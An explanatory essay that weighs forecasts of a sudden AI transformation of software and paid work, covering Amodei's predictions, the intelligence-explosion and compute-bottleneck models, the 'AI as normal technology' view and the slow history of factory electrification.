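# Will AI Suddenly Transform Software and Economic Work? The Claims and the Evidence

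## What is claimed, and what would make a change sudden

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and code and can then produce both. Since 2025 they have taken over much of the work of writing software, mostly as coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. The companies that build them and the economists and computer scientists who study them disagree about how this will affect programmers and paid work in general. Published forecasts range from mass unemployment before 2030 to a slow adjustment over decades. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about what will happen and partly because they use the same words for different events.

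One of the most quoted forecasts about software comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At Davos in January 2026, he said he thought "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end" (World Economic Forum transcript). That puts the date between July 2026 and January 2027. He said "I don't know" just before giving the estimate, but Fortune (2026) left those words out when it quoted him.

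Amodei's forecast is about what a model does, and he attached no number of jobs to it. He offered it as a step in an argument about AI research, in which models that code well help build better models, which then help build the next ones. He added that AI cannot speed up every part of this loop, and named chips, chip manufacturing and training time. On employment, he gave a slower estimate of one to five years for heavy losses in entry-level office work. He explained that the two dates differ because labour markets adapt and because workers are replaced some time after models become able to do their work.

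### Four claims that need separating

Discussion of remarks like Amodei's tends to slide between four claims:

- AI writes most new code.
- AI completes software tasks from request to delivery.
- Employers need far fewer software engineers.
- Machines do most economic work.

Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the next, though people often offer it as if it did. There is an example of this for each step.

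The claim that AI writes most new code is the easiest to check. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had largely given up coding by hand, and so had an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon. "100%, I don't write code anymore," Roon wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of two Anthropic studies, reports that Claude now writes over 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its own repository. Yet agents at the company spend 80% of their time idle until an employee replies. Some have presumably finished and lack new instructions, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents get stuck, but it does mean that people still steer the work between request and delivery. Delivering software takes work beyond writing code, and Amodei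 said at Davos that his engineers let the model write the code, then edit it and "do the things around it".

Even if agents could carry most requests through to delivery, demand for engineers might hold up. Amodei made this argument himself in May 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Once machines do 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and get through about ten times as much. The number of engineers then stays the same if customers want ten times as much software, but falls by 70% if they want only three times as much.

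Some teams at Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, seem to be producing more without shrinking. The company's technology chief said in *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026) that their engineers write essentially no code themselves and produce up to five times as much, and that the teams are "not necessarily getting smaller". Orosz also heard from about 20 engineering leaders who described shrinking teams. At one agricultural company, teams of six to ten people were turning into teams of three or four. A firm can halve its teams and keep every engineer by running twice as many, so team size is weak evidence about demand.

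Anthropic's own staffing is more informative. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Over the previous year the company tripled in size and added technical posts, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese-language account of the study, though a company growing that fast would probably be hiring in any case. But the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Demand for beginners can therefore drop sharply while demand for engineers as a whole rises.

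The last step, from one profession to the whole economy, has a historical counterexample in farming. Farming once employed most people, but machines took over most of the work, and the workers' descendants moved into factories and then offices. Amodei cited this history at Davos, putting the old share at 80%. Something similar could happen to programmers. In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published a model of the US economy with several scenarios for 2030. In the one they call "substantial", AI can do half of all knowledge work, knowledge workers' wages stagnate, and some programmers and call-centre staff may have to retrain for trades such as electrical work. *Anthropic又发文：AI时代的经济会是什么样子？*, a Chinese-language report on the model by 鲍, describes how other workers gain. Many programmers would have a miserable decade in this scenario, but people would still do most of the work in the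 economy.

### Tasks, jobs and output

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up tasks and jobs. A task is one unit of work with a result, while a job is a bundle of tasks plus responsibility for the outcome. According to 鲍, Anthropic's economists use a nurse as an example. The nurse still bathes patients. AI helps draft discharge instructions and plan shifts, takes over recording vital signs and ordering supplies, and creates some new work, such as checking triage decisions proposed by AI.

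Of these, only the recording and the ordering count as automation, in which a machine does a task to the required standard without a person doing or redoing it. The discharge instructions count as assistance, because the nurse still has to finish them and answer for them. A whole job is automated only if machines do every task in it or an employer reassigns the remaining tasks to someone else. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, searched O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, for occupations in which Claude handles every task. He found none, Lichtenberg reported in July 2026. McCrory was measuring how people use Claude, so his finding doesn't show what a later model could do. It also doesn't rule out automation by reassignment, since five people could do the tasks left over from ten jobs even if no occupation were fully automated.

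Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and workplaces, including the reorganisation firms need to use it well. A model may be able to do a task years before most employers use it for that task. Amodei's lag between capability and job losses is partly a diffusion lag, and its length is one of the main points in dispute.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when machines automate tasks or help people do them, and the size of the rise depends on how much of the working day those tasks fill. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill a fifth of all working hours, it saves a tenth of those hours, and output per hour rises by about 11%, provided that people use the freed time equally productively. So a tool that makes one task twice as fast can raise a firm's productivity only modestly. Higher productivity does not by itself imply fewer workers, just as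 faster coding need not mean fewer engineers.

### The white-collar predictions

Warnings about office work in general reached a wide public in May 2025, when Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published an interview with Amodei. Its two best-known figures, half of entry-level jobs lost and unemployment of 10–20%, are Axios's paraphrase rather than direct quotations, though Amodei stood by the first at Davos. Other executives issued similar warnings, and Angelo's *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (2026) collects several of them. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* gives the fullest wording of the Microsoft prediction.

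| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | An AI that can "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" | "Probably in 2025" | Axios |
| May 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% (paraphrase) | One to five years | Axios |
| 2025 | Jim Farley, Ford | Half as many white-collar jobs in the US (paraphrase) | None reported | Angelo |
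| January 2026 | Elon Musk, SpaceX | AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence (paraphrase) | As early as 2026 | Angelo |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Even odds of AI with all human cognitive abilities (paraphrase) | By the end of the decade | World Economic Forum |
| February 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | "Most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" | 12 to 18 months | The Decoder |
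| June 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" | None reported | Lichtenberg |

These predictions are about quite different things. Musk and Hassabis were talking about capability, and Suleyman about the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. Farley was talking about jobs, and Amodei about both jobs and unemployment. These distinctions are quickly lost when the predictions are repeated. Suleyman spoke of most tasks, for example, but the headline of Angelo's article applies his 18-month timeline to "all white-collar work".

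High unemployment and high growth can occur together in these forecasts. In the *Axios* interview, Amodei imagined an economy growing at 10% a year in which 20% of people have no job. Hassabis was calmer about the near term. Over about five years, he expected AI to disrupt some jobs, create other, more valuable ones, and slow junior hiring somewhat. He regarded anything after human-level AI as unknown.

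### How fast is sudden?

A claim of "sudden" change is clear only if it states which quantity changes, by how much and over what period. According to 华尔街见闻, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer commits grew fivefold in six months. That is a sudden change in the amount of code, but it would not be visible in national output. A workable definition of a sudden transformation is a large change in employment, output or growth within about five years, fast enough to show as a break in the trend.

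The trend is slow for output and surprisingly fast for jobs. US labour productivity has grown by an average of roughly 2% a year since the late 1940s, or about 10% over five years. If AI doubled that rate for a single year, statisticians would struggle to tell the effect from noise. Five years at the doubled rate would leave output per hour about a tenth higher than otherwise, which would be hard to miss.

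*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) sets out Anthropic's scenarios for the US economy, starting from output of about $30.98 trillion in January 2026. Without AI, output reaches $33.56 trillion by January 2030, growing 2.0% a year. It reaches $34.10 trillion in the modest scenario (2.4% a year), a gain that most people would never notice, $36.34 trillion in the substantial one (4.1%), and $44.44 trillion in the extreme one (9.4%). The 15% growth in Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) comes from the extreme scenario, and since that is well above the four-year average, growth must speed up during the period. The extreme scenario would clearly be a sudden change and the modest one clearly would not. The substantial scenario is borderline because growth is twice the normal rate, but the economy ends up only 8% larger than it would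 have been without AI.

Which scenario people find plausible depends heavily on what they think AI will be able to do. Anthropic put the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults. On average, the employees expected AI to be able to take over 75% of their work by 2030, while the public expected 28%. According to Zhou's summary, putting those answers into an economic model gives growth in 2030 of 17.1% and 5.4% respectively. Employees of an AI company see the newest systems up close, but they also chose to work there, presumably in part because they expected AI to achieve a great deal, so their answers are poor evidence of who is right.

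The natural comparison for employment is with occupations that machines have shrunk before. Farm work fell from roughly 41% of US employment in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, one of the largest such declines on record. Its share shrank by about 3% a year. At the slow end of Amodei's range, entry-level office jobs would halve in five years, which requires a fall of 13% a year, more than four times as fast.

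That pace would not require mass layoffs. In a typical recent year, quits, layoffs and retirements in the United States add up to about two-fifths of total employment. If entry-level office jobs turn over at that average rate, employers could halve the number of these jobs in five years by leaving one vacancy in three unfilled. Turnover varies widely by occupation, so one in three is only illustrative. But because employers can cut jobs this way, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, call layoffs the wrong signal and look for slower hiring instead. Unemployment is a separate measure, because people who fail to get one job may find another. It was 4.2% in June 2026, and even the bottom of Amodei's range would more than double it.

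There are three main positions on whether a change of this size is coming. Many AI developers and some forecasters expect AI to take over software development and then most other work within a few years, while also speeding up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades as people and organisations adjust to it. Some economists argue that the tasks hardest to automate will limit how fast things change overall, however quickly machines learn to do the rest.

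## The case for a transformation within a few years

People who expect a transformation within a few years think AI will first speed up its own development, and will take over most other work only after it has become far more capable than it is today. Their forecast could therefore hold even if ordinary firms are slow to adopt today's coding agents.

The best-known version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues released in April 2025. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) summarised it as a prediction that AI agents would outdo people at virtually every task within two years. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has also given a wider range. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), it expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, or between about 2027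 and 2035. Amodei, who described the same loop at Davos, has argued that it could turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote him among several industry figures who take the idea seriously. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, has worked out much of the argument in economic models.

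The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems complete longer and longer software tasks, and the length grows exponentially.
2. Software work is the main labour in AI research, so AI systems take over most of that research.
3. Automated research produces better AI systems, which do research faster still.
4. Once AI systems surpass people at most cognitive work, companies can copy them at once, and the systems themselves help with adoption and robotics.

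### Why software comes first

The evidence for exponential growth comes mainly from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The forecast depends on this horizon continuing to grow until it covers projects that take people months or years. The AI Futures Project allows for growth that becomes faster than exponential. There is a good argument for expecting this eventually, because a system that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at fixed intervals would never reach. But METR points out that the project's timelines depend heavily on how sharply growth speeds up, and little data exists on that.

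Diffusion hardly matters at this stage because, as the AI Futures Project argues, AI companies face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone else and already use their latest models in their own work.

It is less certain how much of the research those models can take over. Writing code and running experiments fill much of a researcher's day, but somebody also has to decide which experiments are worth running. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of "taste" among the things that could keep AI research dependent on people.

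Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects that, by the end of 2026, AI systems will manage half of the software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs little invention. It is less optimistic about research, and puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of 15%.

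### How *AI 2027* gets from coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company through several generations of models. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any person. In the scenario, these are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only about four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research and each extra coder adds less. By September a newer model is also better than people at research. Hundreds of thousands of copies, each thinking at about 50 times human speed, make algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast. A shortage of chips for experiments prevents a larger gain.

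Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best people at every kind of thinking, follows within months. Because it fears losing to China, the US government deploys the systems in the economy and the armed forces, where they design robots and plan the factories that build them.

The scenario's ratios are more informative than its dates. Fifty thousand programmers at 30 times normal speed do the work of 1.5 million, yet they produce only a fourfold speed-up, so the scenario already assumes steeply diminishing returns. Progress still accelerates in the scenario because even a modest speed-up brings the next model sooner, and that model produces a larger speed-up. The question is whether such gains build on one another or peter out.

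### The research feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. An "intelligence explosion" is the rapid rise in capability that could follow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the classic case as a loop in software in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

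A short equation shows when the loop accelerates. Let A be the quality of AI software, in the sense of how much useful work it gets from a fixed stock of chips. Two forces govern how fast A improves:

- **Effort.** Research effort rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The exponent a says how strongly progress responds. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress. If a is 0.5, doubling the effort raises progress by only 41%.
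- **Difficulty.** Researchers make the easy improvements first, so ideas get harder to find as A rises. The exponent b says how quickly. If b is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, the team's percentage gain halves each time A doubles.

Together they give

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × A^a

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

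growth rate = k × A^(a−b)

If a is larger than b, the growth rate rises as the software improves, even without more chips or people. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If a is smaller than b, better software still helps researchers, but difficulty rises faster than their effort does, and progress slows.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b), so each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last. Suppose b is 1. With a = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. With a = 0.8, it takes about 1.15 times as long. These ratios look close, but they compound. If the first doubling takes a year, the times run as follows:

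| | a = 1.2 | a = 1 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| All ten (a 1,024-fold gain) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since something would stop the process first. The equation is useful if it holds for a substantial period before that point, but nobody knows how long it would hold.

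Ord derives the same equation from a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In that theory a cannot exceed 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Acceleration then requires b to be below 1. But the pattern of doublings depends only on the difference between a and b, so a = 0.8 with b = 0.6 gives the same doubling times as a = 1.2 with b = 1.

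The historical record shows that b is well above zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. For AI, it is unclear whether a is larger than b. Whitfill and Wu think earlier estimates leave acceleration possible, though the evidence is imperfect and mixed. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that a one-point gain on an index of AI capability has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. That is below the 15% that self-sustaining acceleration would require, but it has been rising.

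Models that count AI researchers as if they were interchangeable have another problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, so the paper separates efficiency (research output per unit of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all). Running more copies of an AI system doesn't help with tasks that none of the copies can do.

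The equation counts gains in efficiency but not gains in intelligence, and a company could pursue both. Ord therefore regards it as something of a lower bound on how explosive the process might be.

Ord adds a limit that most earlier models ignore, which is the time each cycle of the loop takes. If a new AI model takes six months to build, researchers must wait that long before it can help them build the next one. Ord shows that while this "generation time" stays fixed, progress cannot become infinite at any date, however large the improvements become. Progress could still be faster than exponential. For example, if each six-month generation brought twice as many doublings as the last, successive generations could make software 2 times, then 4 times, then 16 times better, which would be fast enough for a transformation within a few years.

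### Would research run short of computing power?

Researchers often cannot tell which AI ideas work until they run experiments, and experiments require chips. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might be left waiting to run their experiments.

Economists express this worry through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. Davidson calculates the ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving research labour and computing power equal weight. By one estimate, the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research resembled manufacturing, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers working with today's chips would make progress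 only about six times as fast as it is now. At an elasticity of 0.83 the ceiling is about 32 times, and at 1 there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they examined how far the companies shifted towards it. Their simpler calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. In their other calculation, the scarce input is experiments close in size to the newest models, and these experiments become more expensive as the models grow. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

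Neither number deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Their theoretical result is more reliable. If the elasticity is below 1, a lasting explosion on fixed hardware requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

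Davidson's main reply is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same hardware, so the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed. Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are those close to the size of the largest models, and that better algorithms do not allow more of these because the largest models grow as well. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, since training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these large experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

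This is a good reply because it appeals to something that has already happened, but it is not decisive. Total computing power grew enormously over the same years, and Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on that growth. Nobody has yet seen what happens to AI research when the number of researchers rises sharply but the number of chips stays fixed.

Davidson also argues that estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, whereas the workers added to AI research would also be smarter and faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. His other arguments have less evidence behind them. For example, he thinks it implausible that the speed-up would be capped below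 ten times, but he bases this largely on his own reasoning and on conversations with researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He is one of the idea's main proponents, but he gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training compute in less than a year. That would be an extreme acceleration, and a much weaker one would still be sudden by the standards of the wider economy.

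### From AI research to other work

It takes decades to raise and train a human expert. A trained model can run on any suitable chip, so a company with one AI system that matches a good accountant can run as many copies as its chips support. People who predict a fast transformation expect the supply of skilled labour to jump once such systems exist, if there are enough chips to run them for less than a human wage.

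Firms would still have to put the systems to work. The AI Futures Project argues that the speed of adoption will depend more on the most eager users than on cautious institutions. Specialised software that predicts sepsis is still little used in hospitals, where adopting it requires long meetings, expert installation and staff training. Chatbots needed none of this, and in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A general tool can therefore spread quickly without an institution's approval. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still treats the patient, so its rapid adoption as an assistant is weak evidence of how soon machines will do the job alone.

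Narayanan and Kapoor object that some kinds of learning cannot be hurried. They argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them gather experience any faster. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because today's AI learns little from each hour on the road, and research can improve that. The example shows that learning to drive does not inherently take decades, but it does not help predict when AI will learn as efficiently as a teenager.

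The AI Futures Project accepts that building robots and refitting factories will be harder than adopting software, but it expects superintelligent systems to help with the engineering and to influence governments to cut red tape. Its answers to several practical obstacles therefore assume that AI has already accelerated AI research enough to produce superintelligence. If AI research speeds up only modestly, those obstacles remain about as large as they look now.

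### What happens to growth when machines can do every task

Investment alone cannot normally keep an economy growing fast. A second computer on an employee's desk adds less than the first, because the same person has to use both. Machines that can do every task would remove this limit. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes artificial labour as labour-like in production, because it does the work that people used to do, and capital-like in accumulation, because investors can pay for more of it.

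In the simplest version of such an economy, doubling the stock of machines doubles output. The growth rate is then

growth = s × P − d

where s is the share of output that the economy invests, P is yearly output per unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Some illustrative numbers show the effect. Suppose that the economy invests a quarter of its output, that its capital is worth three years of output (so P is one-third) and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 3.3%. If better technology doubles P, growth rises to 11.7%, and if P doubles again, growth reaches 28%. In an ordinary economy, doubling productivity makes people richer but does not permanently raise the growth rate. Here it does, and because machines also do the research, P would keep rising.

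Cunningham and colleagues credit Aghion, Jones and Jones with deriving the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether widespread automation could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted.

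Someone can expect explosive economic growth without expecting a software explosion. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* reports that Erdil and Besiroglu disagree most strongly with the AI Futures Project about an unknown that governs how well research would continue with a fixed stock of chips. Growth theory offers a route to explosive growth that doesn't depend on fixed hardware being enough, because a richer economy can buy more chips. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), which is built around this route, better algorithms and investment in computing power let AI do more tasks, the extra output pays for more investment, and the cost of expanding quickly slows the process.

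The expansion could also be hard to finance. Edhan and Hellman point out that workers' savings fund part of today's investment, and automation may shrink workers' incomes. Rapid automation could therefore reduce the money available for further automation until the owners of machines save enough to fund it themselves.

Physical equipment would also limit the pace. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, assume that thinking and physical capital complement each other. Once AI can do every essential task in their model, the slowest-growing necessary input is hardware such as computers and robots, and output ends up growing at the same rate as that hardware. An economy growing at 30% a year would need to double its stock of chips, robots, factories and power plants roughly every two years and eight months, and even a superintelligent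 system would have to build them.

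## The case for gradual change over decades

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. They think that even rapid progress in AI research would reach the economy slowly, because most of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory.

### Four stages and what slows each one

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the theory, which divides progress into four stages. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt to make good use of them. A more capable model directly advances only the first stage. The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers need to see how a product fails in use before they can improve it.

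Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, pairs each stage with an example, a way to measure it and the things that limit its speed:

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Reliability lags behind capability |
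| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and customs |

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Simple models are easier to check, and complex ones can fail in ways their developers did not foresee. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators add to the delay where they require certification, but hospitals would have reason to be careful even without regulation.

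Other delays come from the need to learn in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. It could play as many games as its computers allowed, and losing did no harm. Driverless cars, as the previous section described, had to gather experience much more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem in medicine and economic policy, where new knowledge often requires experiments on people. Firms also hold much knowledge that nobody has written down, which a model cannot learn by reading.

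Laws and liability rules change even more slowly, because many people must agree to the changes. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are now clear. Firms that could be sued for an AI system's mistakes may also hold back from using it, even where no rule forbids it.

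Even people who are free to use AI need time to learn what it is good for. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that this use raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. These figures are more than two years old, but they show that many people can use a technology without using it much.

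The theory is partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should keep people in control of important decisions, and they expect firms to want this too, because poorly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. Second Thoughts summarizes the theory as a prediction that AI will not quickly become capable enough to break the pattern of past technologies, combined with a choice to keep people in control. That choice could be hard to sustain if less cautious competitors did better.

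### How factories took forty years to use electricity well

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David answered in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electric dynamos.

Thomas Edison was selling electricity from central power stations by 1882, and electric motors were driving factory machinery within a year or two. They then spread slowly. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give these figures for American manufacturing:

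| Year | Share of factories' mechanical power from electric motors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1890 | Well under 0.5% | David |
| 1899 | About 5% | David |
| 1904 | About 11% | David |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | David and Wright |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | David and Wright |

The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains why the first electric motors disappointed factory owners. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Some owners replaced only the engine with an electric motor. They saved less than they had hoped, and until about 1910 many of their competitors chose steam over electricity.

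Many electrified factories used "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through them faster, and workers could alter one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983) found that engineers and entrepreneurs of the time saw electric power and better factory organisation as closely linked.

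Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. Their old plants still worked, and scrapping them early would have lost money. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914–17. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50–70% higher than ten years before. That gave owners a strong reason to save labour just as investment was booming.

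The gains were large when they came. Total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few exceptional industries cannot explain the change.

Other research complicates this lesson. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that factories gained a lot by electrifying, but that limited finance and infrastructure kept many from doing so. Some of the delay therefore had little to do with redesigning the work. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity from electric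 power. The American surge may have owed a good deal to American conditions, including the rise in wages that David and Wright themselves stress.

Much of what delayed electrification does not apply to AI. Offices already have the internet connections they need, and accounting firms don't have to replace buildings designed around belt-driven machinery. But firms still need to work out new ways of organising work and persuade people to adopt them. Electrification is good evidence that a powerful technology can take a long time to produce its benefits, but it gives no particular reason to expect that AI will also take forty years.

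### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse at first, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Statisticians count a machine as investment when a firm buys it, but they mostly leave out the value employees create when they spend months redesigning procedures and retraining one another, even though that work should also earn money later.

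Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each producing $100,000 of output a year. For one year, ten of them stop their usual work to rebuild the firm's procedures around AI. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million. Hours are unchanged, so measured labour productivity falls by 10%, even if the new procedures are worth what they cost. If the procedures then raise each employee's output by 15%, measured output rises to $11.5 million once all 100 return to their usual work. On a graph, productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

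The error later reverses, because the firm is using organisational know-how that statisticians never counted as capital. Its total factor productivity then looks higher than it is.

David gives two more reasons why the early figures may be poor. Firms spend money on approaches that turn out to be dead ends, and they often use a new technology to improve services in ways the statistics miss, such as keeping an airline booking line open all night. He expects the changes to take "decades, rather than years", and does not treat the eventual gains as guaranteed.

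The J-curve is a reason not to conclude too much from weak productivity figures, but it also makes the theory of gradual change harder to test. A firm that is reorganising well and a firm that is wasting its money can look the same for years. The curve also doesn't imply any particular delay, so someone who expects a sudden transformation could accept it and think the dip will be short.

### Deciding, executing and delivering software

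Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June 2026 that software supports their theory of slow change, because capable coding agents had arrived and mass layoffs had not followed. Software should be a hard test of that theory, since the industry has few regulatory barriers and programmers adopted the agents very quickly. They describe software engineering as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, execute the plan by designing and writing the code, and deliver the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. AI mainly compresses the middle layer, and they argue that better models alone will not compress the other two.

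Coding and related tasks may take up less of developers' time than outsiders assumed. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) cites a 2019 study of about 6,000 Microsoft developers, who on a typical day spent 15% of their time writing or reading code, 14% debugging, 8% running tests and 2% on documentation. If AI cut the time spent on these tasks to zero and the rest of the day stayed the same, each developer would get through about 64% more work. By contrast, Amodei's example, in which machines do 90% of the job, gives a tenfold increase. More recent research that Wladawsky-Berger describes also suggests that faster coding has a limited effect on output. One kind of coding agent raised the number of lines written by 741% but software releases by only 20%.

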